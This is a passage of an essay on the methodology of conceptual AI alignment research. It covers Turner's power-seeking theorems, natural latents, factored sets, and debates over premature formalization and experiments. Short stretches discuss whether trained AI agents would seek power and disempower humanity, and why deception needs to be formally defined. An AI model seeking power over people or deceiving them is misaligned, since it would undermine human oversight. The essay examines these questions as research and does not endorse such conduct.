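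Thorstad also objects that we can't infer how likely training is to produce certain arrangements of values from how many of them there are. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Each crime we add to the list increases the number of arrangements that favor crime, but doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. I find this convincing as a criticism of the counting argument, but less reassuring about AI, because it assumes that training gives a system roughly decent values, which is a large part of what's in dispute. Even if the theorems apply, an agent with power in Turner's sense is only in a good position to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. We need further argument to conclude that it would disempower humanity.

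The basic idea may survive these objections. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalizes it again in abstract decision theory, with three strengths of instrumental convergence and several definitions of power. Power is a convergent goal under each definition, though to different degrees. The paper concludes that such results are more likely to predict the behavior of AI systems that have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Using several definitions is close to Shimi's advice to build several models, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

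Wentworth's work on abstraction has held up better, although its mathematics became much harder. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents that make the same predictions must also have matching concepts. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. It is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once you know the latent, two parts of the world give no further information about each other.
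- *Redundancy:* either part alone is enough to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both. You can estimate it from any sizable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are nearly independent once you know the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is always a function of any other latent that satisfies mediation. So if Alice's concept is natural and Bob's explains the same two parts of the world, Alice's can be worked out from Bob's. They also prove the converse. Bob could use either part of the world itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, each part alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. This is the kind of argument Wentworth had asked for in 2021, because no other definition would provide the guarantee. But natural latents don't always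 exist, and the agents must already agree on how to divide the world into parts.

The paper's history also illustrates Shimi's point about elegance. An earlier version used a messier definition that allowed random noise in the latent. In a forum post that accompanied the new paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, the authors explain that they knew the noise-free definition was cleaner but worried it would be less general. They switched after proving that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a comparable noise-free one does too, but one step of that proof turned out to be wrong. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding the error and proves a version of that step with a different measure of approximation.

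In 2026 Lorell used language models to find a new proof of the full result, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The proof shows that there is always a noise-free latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2. Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose. As Shimi had said of number theory, the question needed much more advanced mathematics to answer than to state, which took only basic probability.

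*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) corrects a misfit in an established formalism. It represents possible worlds as combinations of independent factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. For instance, if X is the result of one coin toss and Y is whether a second toss matches it, X depends on one coin and Y on both, so X comes before Y. X and Y are statistically independent if the second coin is fair, but not if it is biased. Garrabrant proved that two variables' histories share no factors exactly when the variables are independent whatever the probabilities of the factors. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, with an adjusted definition of history.

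Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, recast this theory and showed what it adds to causal graphs, the standard tool. For example, the energies of a gas's particles determine its temperature, which an imperfect thermometer measures. If you know the temperature, learning the energies doesn't help you predict the reading, and neither does learning the temperature if you know the energies, because you can already calculate it. No causal graph can represent both facts and also show that the reading depends on the gas. A factored space can, because it handles variables that are functions of other variables. The theory covers only discrete variables. Garrabrant and colleagues hope it will help people understand systems that refer to themselves, but they describe this use as speculative.

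Turner's theorems used simple mathematics but still fit their subject poorly, because they represented intelligence as optimality and relied on counting states. A researcher could make the same choices with more advanced tools. But the simplicity probably made the problem easier to find, since Thorstad only had to change one part of a small diagram.

This also supports the "equal and opposite advice" at the end of *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, that philosophers and most social scientists should formalize more. Shimi thought the post could do these readers the most harm, and hoped they would be encouraged to try by learning how simple the mathematics can be. Dreamland is an example of a simple mathematical model built by a philosopher.

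## Is formalizing a concept the test of having understood it?

On 30 August 2021, less than four weeks after the post on traps, Shimi published *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, which divides the field in two. Applied research consists of running experiments and adapting existing fields such as machine learning, while conceptual research includes deconfusion. An older MIRI post had described the path to safe AI as going from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Shimi objected that conceptual research isn't just turning philosophy into mathematics, and repeated the earlier post's warning against formalizing too early.

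Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought Shimi had misread the older post. Its main example was the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which Bensinger considered a case of deconfusion rather than "merely formalizing" something. Shimi admitted to exaggerating, but said that MIRI's work had convinced several people, himself included, that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute. Bensinger also explained why MIRI had worked on subjects like decision theory, even though nobody expected a safe AI to look like decision theory. He said that researchers who are confused about something so basic are probably in no position to find a good approach, just as someone who doesn't know whether chess is computable is in no position to design a good chess program.

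### A one-way test

Another commenter turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument. The commenter claimed that a completely clarified concept will, almost by definition, have a natural formalization, and that anyone who writes it down will plainly see the original concept in it. So people who think they understand a concept but can't formalize it should suspect that they may still be confused. The commenter borrowed a question from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about whether you understand a property well enough to write a program that has it. The program may be useless, but writing it helps you find out whether you understand the property as well as you think. If researchers need such checks, they will produce many formalisms that look like mistakes even when their work is productive.

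The phrase "premature formalization" comes from this comment. The commenter offered "premature" as an unkind word for a formalism that doesn't perfectly capture the concept, and "unnecessary" for one that doesn't usefully capture it at all. Here "premature" describes how well the formalism fits the concept, though the word more naturally describes timing. A researcher who knows exactly what a simplified model leaves out hasn't necessarily formalized too early.

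If understanding a concept guarantees that one can formalize it, then failing to find a formalization is evidence of confusion. Finding one proves little, because confused people write formulas too. The Bell engineers in Wentworth's fable had a precise measure of information and still lost their secrets. The commenter would have to answer that a good formalization evidently contains the concept. But the researcher has to judge whether it does, and *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* tells readers to distrust the certainty they feel about a clean formula. Failure to formalize can mislead as well. Faraday never wrote down Maxwell's equations, and it would be odd to conclude that he was as confused about electromagnetism as everyone else.

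Shimi replied that how much formality a concept needs depends on its application. Putting a concept into a program requires formalizing it, but many applications, perhaps most, don't. He listed ideas that had been valuable in alignment without a complete formalization, including deception, myopia (roughly, an AI system's caring only about the short term) and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People use the orthogonality thesis to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind. To do so, they need a reason to think that a machine can be intelligent without being kind, and a formula for intelligence would add little.

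The commenter had cited Turner on power-seeking, Wentworth on abstraction and Garrabrant on Cartesian frames, an earlier way of describing how an agent's choices and its environment together determine what happens. The commenter's claim was that all three had produced formalisms because they had understood their subjects. Shimi answered that only the abstraction work was considered to have fully clarified its concept. For example, one couldn't yet apply Turner's formalism unambiguously to every convergent subgoal. He thought the value of all three came from moving back and forth between the mathematics and the informal intuitions.

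Shimi then conceded the central claim, that anyone who has totally clarified a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program. He maintained only that deconfusion can be useful before that point. The commenter accepted that people can make progress without formalizing, and that Shimi was better placed to judge whether researchers were producing too many useless formalisms.

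Shimi and the commenter still disagree about practice. The commenter expects a researcher to use an imperfect formalism as a check and learn from its failure, while Shimi expects many researchers to grow attached to it. Which of them is right depends on how researchers behave, and neither offered evidence beyond experience. Shimi's own formula for goal-directedness fits both accounts, because its precision exposed a flaw that a reader noticed and Shimi had missed.

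### Carnap's more modest standard

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a good formalization could differ considerably from the original concept. In the 1940s he introduced the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. In 1950 he listed four requirements for the replacement: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. His procedure begins by clarifying the old concept informally, much as Garrabrant advised Shimi to do.

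Later philosophers have pointed out a tension between similarity and fruitfulness. We learn little about a concept from a formalism that agrees with it everywhere, so a fruitful formalism will probably depart from it somewhere. Aristotle's logic illustrates this. Debaters in Plato's Academy used analogies and examples as well as strict deductions. Aristotle's definition of a deduction kept only arguments whose conclusion follows by necessity, and his formal system covers only those with two premises and sentences of forms such as "All A is B". Each step made the subject more exact but dropped arguments that people use.

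So a formalism that misses part of a concept can be a success by Carnap's standard and "premature" by the commenter's. Fruitfulness is close to what Shimi means by serving an application. But critics of Carnap such as P. F. Strawson objected that this kind of replacement changes the subject. That is a practical danger in alignment, because a proof that a system is free of "deception" would not be reassuring if the formal definition left out the kind of deception people were worried about.

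### Mathematics as a rough sketch

Researchers can also use mathematics before they are ready to define anything. In a 2019 discussion of agent foundations, a commenter pointed out that people doodle in mathematics, and that physicists and economists do so a lot. These doodles use equations without following established rules, and they sketch a problem about as roughly as words do. The two-state room that illustrates Turner's theorem is one such sketch, since nobody takes it for a realistic picture of an AI.

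The commenter was replying to a critic of agent foundations. The critic agreed that one can doodle in mathematics, but worried that someone who stumbles on a mathematical model easily falls into confirmation bias and stops asking whether it makes sense from first principles. Shimi raised the same concern two years later, and it applies to sketches because they look so much like finished work.

Researchers also disagree about how rough a sketch should be. When reviewers of Wentworth's early work on abstraction complained that it was imprecise, he replied that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality, and otherwise sketch at the level they think they understand. His theorems concerned infinite limits, while real abstractions occur in finite systems. He knew he would need finite approximations but not how best to handle them, so he saw little point in perfecting the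 infinite case. He added that academic incentives favor a full proof with ill-fitting assumptions over a sketch, because the proof is easier to defend.

The reviewers agreed about the incentives, but thought that more precision would lead to useful, true results sooner. They thought a researcher can be precise without being drawn to the wrong questions, and that people who avoid precision risk spending years on important problems without producing anything usable. They had also taken Wentworth's posts to mean that much of the theoretical work was done, but they expected most of it to be in the finite case. Wentworth acknowledged that this case had proved harder than he expected. Even the person who sketches a theory can evidently underestimate how much work remains. Shimi's 2021 remark that the abstraction work had completely clarified its concept was probably too generous.

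### When a concept feels too obvious

In 2022 Shimi himself argued for a use of formalization that has little to do with finishing a definition. He took it from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, whose 1934 book discusses the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry. Euclid's geometry assumes that exactly one parallel to a line can be drawn through a point beside it. Mathematicians had long tried to prove this by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky assumed that there is more than one parallel and treated the strange consequences as theorems of a new geometry. One of these theorems is that the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

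Bachelard thought the main obstacle had been psychological. Euclid's geometry fits everyday experience so well that people took it for a property of the world rather than a tool someone had made. Formalization helps here because a mathematician can follow the axioms without consulting intuition, and the results may eventually change that intuition. Shimi called this "suspension of intuition", and we need it for concepts whose meaning we know too well.

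One reader objected that Euclid had already formalized geometry in five postulates and had spheres to study. On a globe, the shortest paths connecting the north pole and two points a quarter of the way around the equator from each other form a triangle with three right angles, totaling 270 degrees. Astronomers and navigators knew a lot about such figures, yet mathematicians took about two thousand years to connect them with the postulates. (Dropping the assumption about parallels isn't enough to make the connection, because infinitely many shortest paths join the two poles.) The reader suspected that new intuitions emerge after a lot of trying and failing, and that formalization only seems in hindsight to have replaced the old ones.

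Shimi answered that Euclid's formalization made existing intuitions precise, and did this so well that they became even harder to question. On Bachelard's account, mathematicians escaped those intuitions through a further step, when they simplified points and lines into objects they could manipulate algebraically. The dates fit this answer poorly, because David Hilbert's axioms, which made the meaning of "point" and "line" irrelevant to the proofs, appeared in 1899, about seventy years after Lobachevsky first published. Another commenter defended a narrower version that is consistent with the dates, in which mathematicians learned what the new geometry was like by changing an axiom and laboriously working out what followed, and got their intuition from that work.

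Euclid's case also suggests that a formalism can make an assumption harder to notice. A commenter saw the same problem in AI research, where the standard models of reinforcement learning and game theory had for years hidden the assumption that an agent is outside its environment. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence also relies on this assumption. Researchers made progress by relaxing it, as geometers had with the parallel postulate. Shimi agreed, and added that for Bachelard this kind of correction never ends.

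This is consistent with the warning about traps. People understand goal-directedness so little that if they suspended their few good intuitions about it, they would have nothing to check a formula against. By contrast, the separation between agent and environment had seemed too natural to question. Shimi also accepted that formalization often doesn't help. A reader had posted a computer-checked proof that n + m = m + n, which is beyond doubt but hardly explains why the order of addition doesn't matter. The same reader asked how to tell in advance what level of formality will be useful, and Shimi had no general rule.

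### The dispute about experiments

Shimi tests a formalism by asking whether it fits the initial intuitions and whether it serves the application, and researchers can often answer both questions without running an experiment. In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Altair went further and found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to this kind of theory. Altair argued that powerful agents didn't exist, building one to study would be far too dangerous, and existing models didn't show the phenomenon in question. Altair thought researchers already had the information they needed and only lacked an understanding of it. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the claim that there is nothing relevant to observe is now weaker.

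An anonymous critic replied in a comment that for every simplified model that predicts a complex system well, vastly more look similar but fail, and only experiments show which kind one has. The critic considered the famous cases of elegant mathematics that later proved useful misleading, because nobody hears about the mathematics that didn't. The critic also thought there was plenty to experiment on, since humans are agents in some respects and language models are cheap to run. The critic most wanted to know which aspects of such systems are well described as agency, which a better definition of "agent" would not settle by itself.

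The commenter aysja replied by listing ideas that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about relativity. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a method that usually fails can still be worth using if its successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that such theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them against observations and fixed or discarded the flawed versions.

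This is a good description of relativity, but it fits Alan Turing's work less well. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that decides whether any given statement is provable in logic. A single example would have been enough to show that such a procedure exists, but Turing showed in 1936 that none does, and for that he needed a definition that covers every possible procedure. His proof is a demanding application in Shimi's sense.

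Turing's definition of computability turned out to cover exactly the same functions as the very different definitions by Alonzo Church and others. This agreement was the main evidence that Turing's definition was right, and it did not come from experiments either. Wentworth advises triangulating between use-cases to get this kind of agreement, which the later measures of goal-directedness lack.

Much therefore depends on whether agency resembles computation. The critic suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalize, and quoted an old remark by Richard Ngo that people studying happiness or successful startups in this style could spend years on elegant equations with unjustified simplifications. Ngo then joined the discussion and said he had changed his mind dramatically and now thought we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter,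 found the comparison with computation helpful but considered the question open, since the theory of agents might turn out more like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest.

Altair's reply to the critic narrowed the disagreement. Altair had used "experiments" to mean something narrower than all contact with reality, and described constantly worrying about whether an assumption matches reality well enough. Once a theory made strong claims, Altair would look for concrete ways to apply it. After more than three years of work there was no such theory yet, and Altair would not be surprised if it took a few more. That may be a reasonable timescale, but until then an outsider can't distinguish slow progress from work on a theory that will never apply to anything real.

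Cole Wyeth predicted from related theory that language models would approximate an ideal predictor reasonably well without extra training. This predictor considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Wyeth reported that the models apparently do approximate it, but called the evidence very loose.

The critic's check and Shimi's catch different errors. Turner came to regret assuming that trained agents aim for reward. An experiment could show that they don't, but comparing a definition of power with our intuitions could not. However, a researcher could compute Shimi's explainability score for a thousand systems without noticing that adding a constant to every value changes the score.

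*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes focusing first on automating research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, then using that automated research to help automate the rest, which the essay calls conceptual. This gives researchers another reason to formalize, since a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a theorem whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, as it did with Lorell's result on natural latents. But Lean doesn't check whether the definitions capture the intended concept, so it would have accepted a proof that the Bell engineers' signal had zero correlation with the secret message.
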